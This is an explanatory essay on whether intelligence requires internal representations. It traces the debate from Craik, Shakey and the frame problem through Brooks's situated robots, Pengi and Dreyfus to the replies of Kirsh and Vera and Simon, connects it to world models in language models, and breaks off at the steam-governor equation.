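# Does Intelligence Need Representation? The Argument from Situated Robots to Language Models

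## What is an internal representation, and why did early AI rely on it?

An internal representation is a state inside an agent that carries information about something, that the agent uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. A traveller's memory of a street plan is one example. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether intelligence needs such states. In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others argued that a machine could behave intelligently with no inner model of its surroundings. The same question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems learn mostly from text, and people disagree about whether they model the world that the text describes or only the patterns in the text. Both debates draw on a view of thinking that is older than AI.

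### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating the things it is about. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. He describes the bridge in numbers, derives other numbers from them, and turns the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik called these steps translation, reasoning and retranslation, and noted that existing machines, such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor and the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns, already carried out all three.

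Craik used "model" to mean any physical system that "has a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". A model need not look like what it imitates. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine was a set of pulleys on levers, but it added together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the water did. Craik conjectured that nervous systems do something similar. An organism with a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. Shipbuilders likewise designed the *Queen Mary* with the help of a model in a tank, because nobody can afford to experiment with full-sized liners.

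Craik proposed this as a hypothesis and admitted that there was little physiological evidence for it. He also saw that any working model differs from the thing it models and so must break down somewhere.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

AI gave the idea a more definite and more demanding form. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) defined a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns that combine into structures called expressions, and its processes create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out much as a computer runs a stored program.

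Newell and Simon hypothesised that a "physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "sufficient" they meant that a large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence, including a human being, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim, comparable to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and said that it could turn out false. The claim of necessity is easier to refute, since a single generally intelligent agent without symbols would be enough.

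The tide predictor Craik described works because its parts stand in the same relations as the components of the tide. These symbols, by contrast, are arbitrary. A symbol can designate anything, and what it contributes depends on the processes that operate on it. Both proposals nevertheless assume that intelligent action depends on inner stand-ins for outside things.

### Shakey: sense, model, plan, act

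Between 1966 and 1972, a team at the Stanford Research Institute built a robot called Shakey based on this belief. It was a wheeled electronics rack with a television camera, a range-finder, touch-sensitive whiskers and a radio link to a large computer. Shakey became the standard example of what Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called the sense-model-plan-act framework.

Shakey sensed its surroundings by taking a picture and extracting a few facts from it. Those facts went into a model of the world, which in the second version of the robot was a list of statements in formal logic. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, reproduces the list for one set of experiments. Its 170 statements gave details such as the robot's coordinates, the room each box was in, and which doorways were clear.

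The planning program, STRIPS, worked on that list. It described each action by a precondition, a "delete list" of statements that the action makes false, and an "add list" of statements that it makes true. Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, a door joins the rooms, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the model and fails. It then looks for an action whose add list would make the proof possible, and finds pushing the box through the door. That action requires the robot to be in room 2, so getting there becomes the new goal. The robot can achieve it by going through the door, an action whose precondition already holds. STRIPS applies the two actions in order to its list of statements, checks that the original goal now follows, and outputs a two-step plan before the robot has moved.

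Shakey had a library of built-in routines for things like passing through a doorway. With these alone, it could have reached only goals that take a single preprogrammed action, as Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Shakey*, a retrospective co-written by two of the robot's builders. To put actions together in a new order, the robot needed to work out what each would lead to, and it used the model to do this.

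The acting stage was less rigid than critics sometimes suggest. In one experiment in Nilsson's collection, Shakey had to block a doorway with a box, and its plan led through a room whose contents were listed as unknown in its model. The experimenters put an extra box in front of the door Shakey was supposed to use to leave that room. A vision routine detected the obstacle and added it to the model, and the program supervising the plan found a route through a different room.

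Still, Shakey relied heavily on simplified surroundings. The team painted the blocks in plain colours so the camera could find their edges, arranged the lighting to remove most shadows, and fitted dark baseboards to mark where the walls began. Even with this help, Shakey could form and carry out a plan "over a period of hours" on a very good day, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998).

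### The frame problem

A stored description goes out of date whenever the agent acts. Shakey's designers met this problem early. The routine that moves the robot must change the robot's recorded position, "but what else should it have to update"? After the move, a statement that the robot is next to a certain box may also be false. The designers made each routine responsible for updating only a small set of basic statements. Every other statement was stored with a list of the basic statements it depended on. When the program next needed one of these dependent statements, it checked the list and deleted the statement if any of the basic ones were gone.

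The general difficulty is knowing what an action leaves unchanged, which is called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. A logical program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that it does not. But with *M* actions and *N* properties, the number of such axioms approaches *M* × *N*, so twenty actions and a hundred properties require nearly two thousand axioms, each stating that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

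STRIPS avoided listing everything an action leaves unchanged by keeping every fact in the model that the action's delete list did not mention. Logicians wanted to state this convention as a rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express a rule with such open-ended exceptions, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

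Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the technical one, and it is still disputed. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it must update its record of the cup's location but not of the room temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. A robot that stores a few dozen facts can check them all, but one that knows anywhere near as much as a person cannot, so it has to consider only the relevant facts. Which facts are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now empty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because rules for deciding what is relevant would need further rules for recognising which situation the robot is in. One reply is that people overlook consequences too, so a machine can also be allowed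 to stop checking early and sometimes be wrong. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who himself believed in mental representations, objected that this doesn't explain when the machine should stop.

These problems, in the form that troubled Shakey's builders, arise only for an agent that must maintain a description of the world. A robot that looked again whenever it needed to know something would have far less to keep up to date, and by the late 1980s Brooks had concluded that robots were better off without such descriptions.

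### Information, use and error

Shakey's stored statements were clearly representations, because programmers wrote them as such. The internal states of brains and trained networks aren't labelled, so we need a test for whether they represent anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets out two conditions on which philosophical theories have largely converged. The information condition requires that a state reliably carry information about the thing it represents. The use condition requires that this information guide the system's behaviour, so that changing the state would change the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state represents.

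A representation must also be capable of being wrong. In the standard example, flies trigger a certain state in a frog's nervous system, which makes the frog snap at them, but a bee occasionally triggers the same state. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The state could never be wrong, and calling it a representation would add nothing to calling it an effect. The usual solution appeals to function. If natural selection preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then its function is to indicate flies, and a bee that triggers it produces an error. In an artificial system, the function may come from a designer's intentions or from a history of learning. Shakey's model was clearly wrong when it listed the doorway as clear while a box stood in front of it. Philosophers still argue over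 harder cases, and over whether anything inside a language model qualifies as a representation.

### A correlate, a map and a model that runs

People use "model" and "representation" to mean at least three different things, and they create much confusion by treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Suppose a delivery robot has to get from the railway station to a castle on a hill across town.

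The robot's motor grows warmer as it climbs, so motor temperature correlates with closeness to the castle. An engineer could use the temperature to make a fair guess at where the robot was. But the steering doesn't use the temperature, and the robot would take the same turns if someone cooled the motor. The temperature is therefore a mere correlate, because it meets the information condition but not the use condition.

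The robot could have an internal map made up of states, one for each junction, linked as the streets link the junctions, and consult it to choose each turn. If we swapped two junctions in this map, the robot would go wrong at a predictable corner. The relations among the states match relations in the town, and the robot's success depends on that match. This dependence is essential because, as Millière and Buckner note, anyone who looks for structural resemblances will find them everywhere. A map that meets both requirements is a world model in the minimal sense. A simpler robot that turned left whenever its camera detected the bakery might represent the bakery without having a map.

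A robot with a map may still only react, reading off the next turn at each corner. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, could be excellent without involving any foresight. But the robot could also simulate routes before leaving the station. It might follow one as far as the bridge, find that the bridge is closed on Tuesdays, and choose the road by the mill instead. To do this, it needs a world model in the stronger sense, one it can run forward to predict what would happen. Craik's small-scale model was of this kind, and so was Shakey's, since STRIPS worked out the results of actions the robot had not yet taken.

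### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Its developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over what are often trillions of words. To make a chatbot, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each input token becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises using information from other tokens. The weights stay fixed after training but the activations change with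 the text, so a representation of what a particular text is about should be found in the activations.

The two conditions also apply to activations. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To test for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To test for use, they intervene by removing or altering that information inside the network and checking whether the verb changes. When the model picks the wrong verb, researchers can also check whether the probe predicts the wrong number, and whether correcting the activations corrects the verb.

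Grammatical number is a fact about language, but the present dispute is about whether networks represent the things that language describes. One side holds that a network that predicts text well has formed a world model. On this view, its activations contain states that relate to one another as the things described in the text do, and its predictions depend on those states. Some who hold this view mean only a map, while others mean a model that the network can use to simulate what happens next. The other side holds that the network has learned surface statistics, the regularities in which tokens follow which, and that it succeeds by matching new text to patterns in its training data. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a related proposal, that models learn a "bag of heuristics", many local rules of thumb that usually give good answers but sometimes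 contradict one another.

How a language model was trained does not settle whether it has internal representations. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. Inferring a world model from good predictions alone would be equally hasty. If someone asks a language model for directions from the station to the castle, a correct answer might come from an internal map of the town, or from the way people who write about that town usually give directions.

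## What did the situated-robotics researchers reject, and what did their robots do?

Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 1984, a little over a decade after the Shakey project ended. Robots like Shakey had not become much faster by then. Brooks reports in *New Approaches to Robotics* that one pass through sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took one to five minutes, so the plan did not account for anyone who walked in front of the robot during that time. Most of the computing time went into interpreting the sensor data and building the model, and little went into planning or moving. Brooks and several other researchers, working more or less separately, concluded that they should get rid of the model.

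The researchers wanted robots that were both situated and embodied. An agent is situated if it acts in an ongoing environment it senses directly, and embodied if it has a physical body with sensors and motors. An airline reservation system is Brooks's example of a system that is situated but not embodied. It answers thousands of requests a second from a changing database, but it interacts with the world only through messages. A factory robot that sprays paint along a fixed path is embodied but not situated, because it does not sense the shape of the object it is painting.

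### Brooks's conclusion and his hypothesis

In *Intelligence without Representation*, which he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks concluded that for very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and it is better to use the world as its own model (labelled C). He also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems (labelled H).

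Shakey's trouble with stored facts that went out of date best illustrates the reasoning behind (C). Brooks (1990) wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that the world "is always exactly up to date" and contains every detail there is to know. The difficulty for a robot that keeps no record of its own is sensing the right part of the world often enough.

The hypothesis (H) concerns how to divide up the work. In the sense-model-plan-act design, the parts pass representations to one another, and no part does anything useful alone. Brooks proposed dividing the system into behaviours instead, each running from sensing to acting. He had robots to support (C), but (H) also covers human beings, and he had no robots to support that part. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks denied that he was exaggerating for effect and said he believed the approach could "cover the whole story". He admitted that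 nobody could yet say whether it would scale up, and added that the same was true of symbolic AI.

Brooks used an argument from evolutionary time to get from simple creatures to people. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. More than 99.999 per cent of vertebrate history had therefore passed before writing appeared. Brooks inferred that the hard part of intelligence is moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive and reproduce, and that language and reasoning must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

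Brooks saw that the same dates could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps evolution sped up because symbols had appeared, in which case AI researchers should start with symbols and skip the slow part. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, and that symbols designed without a body would not fit the sensors and motors they eventually had to work with. This is reasonable engineering advice but a weaker argument about minds, because elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty. Evolution was not directed toward reasoning, which may have come late because few animals would have gained from it.

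Brooks also questioned what AI programs had achieved. Suppose a room contains a chair and some bananas hanging from the ceiling, out of reach. A child who sees a photograph of the scene can suggest climbing on the chair. Researchers gave a planning program of the time a description instead of the photograph. They told it that there was a person, a chair and some bananas, and that a person can stand on a chair. Brooks argued that picking these facts out of the scene is the hard part of the problem and the essence of intelligence. If researchers do this abstraction themselves, the program has little left to do but search through combinations of the facts. The choice of facts also depends on the task, since an agent deciding whether the bananas are rotten needs a different description. Shakey did start from camera images, but its builders had done some of the abstraction for it with paint and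 dark baseboards.

Some of the best support for (C) came from outside Brooks's laboratory. In the early 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for a vehicle to drive itself along a paved road using a camera. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but Brooks called the resulting models "ludicrously wrong". Teams at the contractor Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University then abandoned the model. Their programs found the road in each image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. The Carnegie Mellon team still returned to full world modelling for its next robot, which Brooks attributed to tradition.

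### Allen: avoid, wander, explore

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture and first demonstrated it on a robot called Allen. Allen had a ring of twelve sonars that measured the distance in twelve directions once a second by timing echoes. It could also estimate its movement from the turning of its wheels. The control program ran on a separate computer and consisted of small units called finite state machines. Each machine is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are plain numbers sent along fixed connections.

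Brooks built the network in layers. He tested each layer on the robot until it produced some useful behaviour, then added the next one on top. All the layers ran at the same time.

The bottom layer, avoid, treated every sonar echo as an object pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell off as the square of the distance. One machine added up the pushes, another ignored the total if it was too weak, and others turned the robot to face away from the obstacles and drove it forward. Suppose a filing cabinet stands 1 metre north of the robot and a chair 2 metres east. In arbitrary units, the cabinet pushes the robot south with a strength of 1/1² = 1, and the chair pushes it west with a strength of 1/2² = 0.25. Together they push with a strength of √(1² + 0.25²), or about 1.03, in a direction 14 degrees west of due south. If someone slides the chair to half a metre from the robot, its push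 rises to 1/0.5² = 4, and the total becomes about 4.1, pointing 76 degrees west of south, almost directly away from the chair. The calculation uses no information about what the object is or whether it is the same object that was there a second ago.

A separate reflex halted Allen if it was driving forward and something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away without hitting anything.

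The next layer, wander, produced a random heading every ten seconds or so and treated it as a pull. If the pull is east with a strength of 1, and the chair is still 2 metres away, adding the pull to the pushes gives 0.75 east and 1 south, so the robot sets off about 37 degrees east of south. It still moves partly east, but veers away from the cabinet.

For this to work, the new heading had to replace the one coming from the avoid layer. Brooks handled such conflicts in two ways. In suppression, a message from a higher layer blocks a connection in a lower one and replaces whatever was travelling along it. In inhibition, the message only blocks the connection. In the version Brooks described in 1990, each block lasted two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. When it stopped, the lower layer took over again. The wander layer did not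 interfere with the halt reflex, which had its own connection to the motors.

The explore layer used the sonars to find distant open space and steer towards it. It inhibited wandering during this search so that the robot stayed still and the observation remained valid. The new heading then replaced the random one in the same sum of pushes and pulls, so Allen often drifted off course around obstacles. The explore layer could not switch off this avoidance behaviour, so it tracked the robot's actual movement through the wheels and sent down corrections.

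By the test set out earlier, Allen represented its surroundings, although only for a moment at a time. The pushes carried information about where obstacles were, steered the robot because of that information, and could be wrong, for instance when a smooth surface reflected the sonar pulse away at an angle. Brooks described them as the "internal representation" that the avoid layer used. He was rejecting a more specific kind of representation, a central, lasting description made of symbols that a reasoning program could manipulate. He later said that he had always allowed for partial models, and his student Maja Matarić built a subsumption robot, Toto, that made maps.

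Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks was really rejecting central control, and that his systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. Müller seems right about control, but his second claim is too strong for Allen. Shakey kept a list of statements that included boxes in rooms it could not see. The closest Allen came to this was its explore layer's running estimate of how far the robot had strayed from its heading.

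Brooks pointed out that Shakey could not have stayed out of the way of people moving around an ordinary room, as Allen did. But Allen could not fetch a box from another room, and in 1991 Brooks acknowledged that no robot working in a more natural setting had yet matched everything Shakey did.

### Herbert, the can collector

Brooks's student Jonathan Connell programmed a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to wander around the laboratory's offices, take empty drink cans from people's desks and bring them back to its starting point. Herbert had thirty infrared sensors to detect nearby obstacles, a laser scanner that could pick out can-shaped objects up to about 12 feet away, a magnetic compass, and an arm with simple sensors on its hand.

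No part of the program kept any state for longer than three seconds, and the behaviours sent no messages to one another. Each behaviour received input from the sensors and sent commands to a network that resolved conflicting commands by a fixed order of priority.

The behaviours coordinated through the world instead. When the laser scanner picked out a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can, and then the wheels stopped. The behaviours that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and started the arm moving whenever the wheels were still. They received no signal that there was a can to pick up. The arm searched with its own sensors and lowered the hand until the fingers were on either side of the can. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which triggered a grasping reflex, and the arm retracted. Because the reflex depended only on the beam,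 the arm would retract the same way if a person handed Herbert a can.

To find its way back, Herbert used rules such as turning left after heading south through a door. It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way home, and the distance between its fingers determined which set it used. The position of the hand took the place of a memory that the robot had found a can.

Connell tested Herbert's separate abilities much more thoroughly than the whole task. Herbert reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours. It set out, collected a can and returned with it only once, in a final demonstration. Brooks blamed the hardware, since a chip worked loose in its socket at least every fifteen minutes on average. One complete run shows that the task can be done without a map or a plan, but not that this method is reliable.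 The return journey also worked only because Connell had designed the rules carefully, presumably using knowledge of how offices and corridors fit together that Herbert lacked.

Herbert looked as if it was planning routes and building maps, but it was doing neither. Brooks wrote that it is very easy for observers "to attribute more complex internal structure than really exists". Another robot in the laboratory gave the same impression of complexity with much less equipment. It followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable visual routines. One tracked a blob in the image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but produced many false alarms while the robot itself was moving. The robot still managed to chase a black rubbish bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. To an onlooker it was clearly following an object, but nothing in its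 program stood for an object that persisted from one moment to the next.

Some in the movement, including Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, thought an observer could legitimately speak of a robot's beliefs and goals even if it manipulated no symbols while it ran. Rosenschein and Kaelbling worked at the institute that had built Shakey, and their robot Flakey drove around ordinary offices. They used a formal language to specify what Flakey should achieve, and a compiler turned the specification into a circuit of logic gates and delays. They disagreed with Brooks about whether the states of such a machine are about anything, and the absence of written statements inside it does not settle that question.

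### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me now

Philip Agre and David Chapman, two graduate students at MIT, worked on the same problem in software. They thought most of everyday life is routine activity, in which people improvise from moment to moment and rarely carry out a plan. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program that "engages in complex, apparently planful activity without requiring explicit models of the world". The program played a video game called Pengo. According to the rules quoted in Hampshire College's *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. A bee that gets close enough kills the penguin. The penguin and the bees can all kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

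Pengi had six visual markers that it could place on things in the game. It might place one on the nearest bee, and the marker would then follow that bee as it moved. A program in Shakey's style would instead have given each bee a name, such as BEE-27, and kept a record of its position. Pengi's network of logic gates took in facts about the marked things and computed conditions such as "a projectile from the north is about to hit the protagonist". Further gates combined these conditions to produce candidate moves, and a fixed order of priority determined which one Pengi made.

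Agre and Chapman called this way of referring to things deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "here" and "this". A state in Pengi stood for the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now. If a different bee started chasing, it filled the same role and the same circuitry dealt with it. Pengi therefore did not have to tell the bees apart, which takes a lot of effort and rarely affects what to do next. But the state lasts only as long as the role does, so a player who needed to recall what a particular bee had done earlier would have to track that bee as an individual.

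Pengi used models slightly more than its makers suggested in their summary. Its visual system could project what would happen if, say, the penguin launched a block, although it did this directly on the current scene and looked only one move ahead. Chapman also objected when people called Pengi reactive, because the positions of its markers served as memory and it could act differently on identical input.

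*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) defended the approach against the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that a system that looks up the right action for each situation, with no planning, needs a table that grows exponentially. His example was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copied any tower it was shown. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead handled all of them using 152 logic gates and a few markers.

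Chapman's program marked the bottom block of the tower to be copied and looked for another block with the same letter. If there were blocks on top of that one, it moved them to the table, one at a time. It then put the block in place, moved its marker up to the next block of the original tower and repeated the routine. The contents of the pile of unwanted blocks didn't matter, so the program could handle nearly all of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements without treating them separately. A planner that described every block would have had to tell them all apart. Chapman concluded that in concrete activity "representation mostly just gets in the way".

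Brooks's complaint about abstraction can be made against both programs. Pengi received a list of icons instead of an image of the screen, and Blockhead read the blocks directly from the simulation's data structures, so their designers had already solved most of the problem of perception. Chapman acknowledged this, and also that Pengi could play only one game, did not improve with practice and could not cope with some kinds of new situation. He accepted that many tasks require people to make plans, and said he did not yet know how to study them.

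### Dreyfus's critique

Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking symbolic AI for two decades by this time. When he assessed Newell and Simon's work in 1963, he recognised ideas he had been teaching as philosophy: Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculation, Descartes's mental representations, and Kant's view that concepts are rules. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus recalls concluding that AI researchers had turned this tradition into a research programme and would repeat its failure.

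Dreyfus based his case on the work of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who wrote *Being and Time*. A programmer might add to a machine's list of facts that hammers are for hammering. For Heidegger this leaves out almost everything, because a hammer makes sense only together with nails, the thing someone is building and the skill of using it. The machine also has to work out when the added fact is relevant. Marvin Minsky, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, proposed storing the relevant facts in "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party. Dreyfus replied that this led to the regress mentioned earlier, because the machine would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party. He thought researchers had merely hidden the problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings like a table of blocks, where they decided beforehand what could be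 relevant.

Dreyfus's alternative was close to what Brooks would later say about robots. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that the meaningful objects around us "are not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain" but the world itself. He repeated this view in a talk at MIT's AI laboratory in March 1986. Several graduate students had invited him. Agre openly based his work on Heidegger's account of routine activity.

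In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks granted that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, but denied that it came from there and said it rested purely on engineering considerations. The dates support him, since he had been building robots for more than a year before Dreyfus's talk. In 1991 he did recommend Dreyfus's criticism of knowledge representation, but warned in a footnote that this was not a "whole hearted embrace of all his arguments".

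The agreement between Dreyfus and Brooks is some evidence for the view they shared, since they started from such different positions, but their claims differed. Dreyfus held that no collection of stored facts and rules could amount to everyday understanding. Brooks held that collecting them was a bad way to build a robot, and he called it an empirical question whether his own approach would do better.

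Dreyfus thought the robots were an important advance, but said that they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, and so "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". He made the same criticism of Pengi, in which a rule dictated the response to a nearby block. The criticism is fair for Herbert, which reached for a can whether or not anyone still wanted one. Dreyfus was less fair in saying that Brooks had put off the question of learning. Genghis, a six-legged robot from the same laboratory as Herbert, learned to walk in a minute or two, after about twenty trials per leg, using a switch on its belly that signalled when it had fallen. But it learned only when to use behaviours that its programmers had already written. Brooks reported that an attempt to have robots acquire new behaviours had failed.

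### The disagreement with the connectionists

The connectionists, whose trained neural networks are the ancestors of today's language models, were also building networks of simple units without a central store of symbols. But they kept the idea of representation, and expected a network to form its own representations, distributed over many units so that no single unit stood for anything in particular. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote the psychologists David Rumelhart and Donald Norman on this kind of memory: "Information is not stored anywhere in particular. Rather, it is stored everywhere."

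Brooks distinguished his work from that of the connectionists, who used large numbers of similar, densely connected units and left the details to training. He and his students designed each finite state machine by hand for a particular job and connected it to only a few others. He was unimpressed by backpropagation, the method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error. It had become popular in 1986, and developers still use it to train language models. Brooks wrote that it learned slowly, needed tuning by hand and could get stuck on poor solutions, and that hardly anyone had made it work on a robot.

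Brooks's deeper objection was that connectionists seemed to hope distributed representations would arise spontaneously in their networks. He wrote in *Intelligence without Representation* that he harboured "no such hopes", because he thought representations were unnecessary and appeared only in the eye or mind of the observer.

Herbert was a good example of the observer's mistake, and anyone who doubted it could read Connell's program and see that it contained no map. A trained network has no program like that to read, because nobody writes the rules it follows. But researchers can still test the disagreement with probes and interventions. If they find a state that nobody designed and that the network uses for the information it carries, the representation is in the network and not just in an observer's description of it. If they can scramble every state that a probe can read and the network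 performs as well as before, Brooks was right about that network.

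## How did the defenders of representation answer?

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh directly after Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*. Other replies followed over the next few years. Some critics said that Brooks's robots already contained representations. That dispute is largely about the meaning of "representation", since both sides agreed on what the wires carried and what the robots did. Other critics said that robots of this kind would never do most of what people do, which is a factual claim that researchers could test by building them. Several critics made both claims, which are easy to confuse.

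### Signals in the wires

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, observed that Brooks's robots are "riddled with wires" whose signals vary with things outside, such as the edge of an object or the movement of a hand. If that is enough for representation, then Brooks accepted representations too. Kirsh did not press the point, because philosophers had no agreed account of what makes one state represent another. He thought Brooks was really arguing against symbolic representation, in which parts combine into larger expressions and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Shakey's statements were symbolic in this sense, since the parts of "box 1 is in room 2" can be rearranged to form "box 2 is in room 1".

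Brooks soon confirmed that his target was narrower. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he called it "invalid" to criticise him for advocating no representation at all. He rejected the traditional schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "partial models of the world", whose form would depend on the task. The robot Toto's map was one such model, and no central program built or read it. This position agrees with his statement in the earlier paper that each layer extracts only the aspects of the world it needs. But Brooks had also denied there, as Müller notes, that the numbers passing between processes were representations even implicitly, which fits less well with his later position.

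After the clarification, Brooks still expected to explain all of human intelligence without symbols. By then, some roboticists were putting a symbolic planner on top of reactive layers. Brooks thought this improved performance a little but only postponed the planner's difficulties.

Müller's view that Brooks was rejecting central control rests on a doubt about the older machines. He argues that a number in Shakey's memory means nothing to the machine, and that it looks like a representation because a programmer can read it as the position of a box. He borrows the example of the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree outside an Australian club. A sign beside it explains that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock carries information, but only for people who look at it. If Shakey's number is like the rock, Shakey had no more representation than Allen did.

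The comparison ignores that Shakey used its list. Shakey drove to the coordinates on it and went wrong when they were wrong, whereas the rock does nothing with its wetness. Müller also discusses the bimetal strip in a thermostat, which is a better comparison. He accepts that the strip's function is to measure temperature, but doubts that it has this function independently of the people who put it there. That doubt, if it is sound, applies equally to Shakey and Allen. But whether or not we call Shakey's list a representation, Shakey could plan with it, and Allen had nothing to plan with.

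### Are situated robots symbol systems?

Herbert Simon, who had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Newell, did not accept that the new robots were exceptions to it. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that these robots "are symbolic systems". They defined a symbol as a pattern that the system can compare with other patterns and treat as the same or different. They kept the earlier account of what it is for a symbol to designate something. The sight of a cat may create the symbol CAT in memory, and this may trigger a motor symbol that designates petting, without needing a plan in between. By this standard, the signal from the broken beam between the robot Herbert's fingers and the command that closes its hand are both symbols.

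Vera and Simon had one fair complaint, that their opponents often wrote as if symbolic theories required every action to follow a plan and every plan to rest on a full description of the world. They replied that a symbol system can act without planning, or can check its surroundings between steps, and that its model of a real scene will be "highly incomplete" and perhaps inaccurate.

But a definition of "symbol" broad enough to cover Herbert weakens the hypothesis it is meant to protect. An intelligent agent without symbols would refute the hypothesis, but such an agent is hard to imagine if nearly any internal pattern that guides action counts as a symbol. The hypothesis also no longer gives roboticists a reason to build Shakey rather than Herbert.

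William Clancey, a researcher on the situated side, thought the broad definition hid a mistake about brains. In *Situated Action*, a response with the same main title, Clancey (1993) called it a category error to treat structures in the brain as the same kind of thing as the symbols people write down. A person makes and interprets the stored descriptions in a program, whereas representations in the brain, Clancey held, are "neither immutable forms nor encoded in some language". He accepted the word "symbol" for both smoke signals and neural maps, as long as researchers distinguished how each develops and works. *Situated cognition*, a paper on the dispute, takes a middle position. It argues that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated claims but overlooked a reading of them that may be revolutionary, and that the whole debate concerns puzzles already familiar from the history of philosophy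 and psychology.

Vera and Simon also doubted that the situated systems, to the extent that they were limited, could be extended to complex tasks. This is a prediction about what the systems could do, so no definition of "symbol" can establish it.

### The arms of the steam governor

The same dispute arose over a much older machine, the governor James Watt fitted to the steam engine. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that minds may work less like computers than like this governor. It keeps the engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed while the steam pressure and the load change. A computer could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the throttle valve, and moving it.

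Watt's governor takes none of these steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball on the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

One equation describes how the arms move:

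d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

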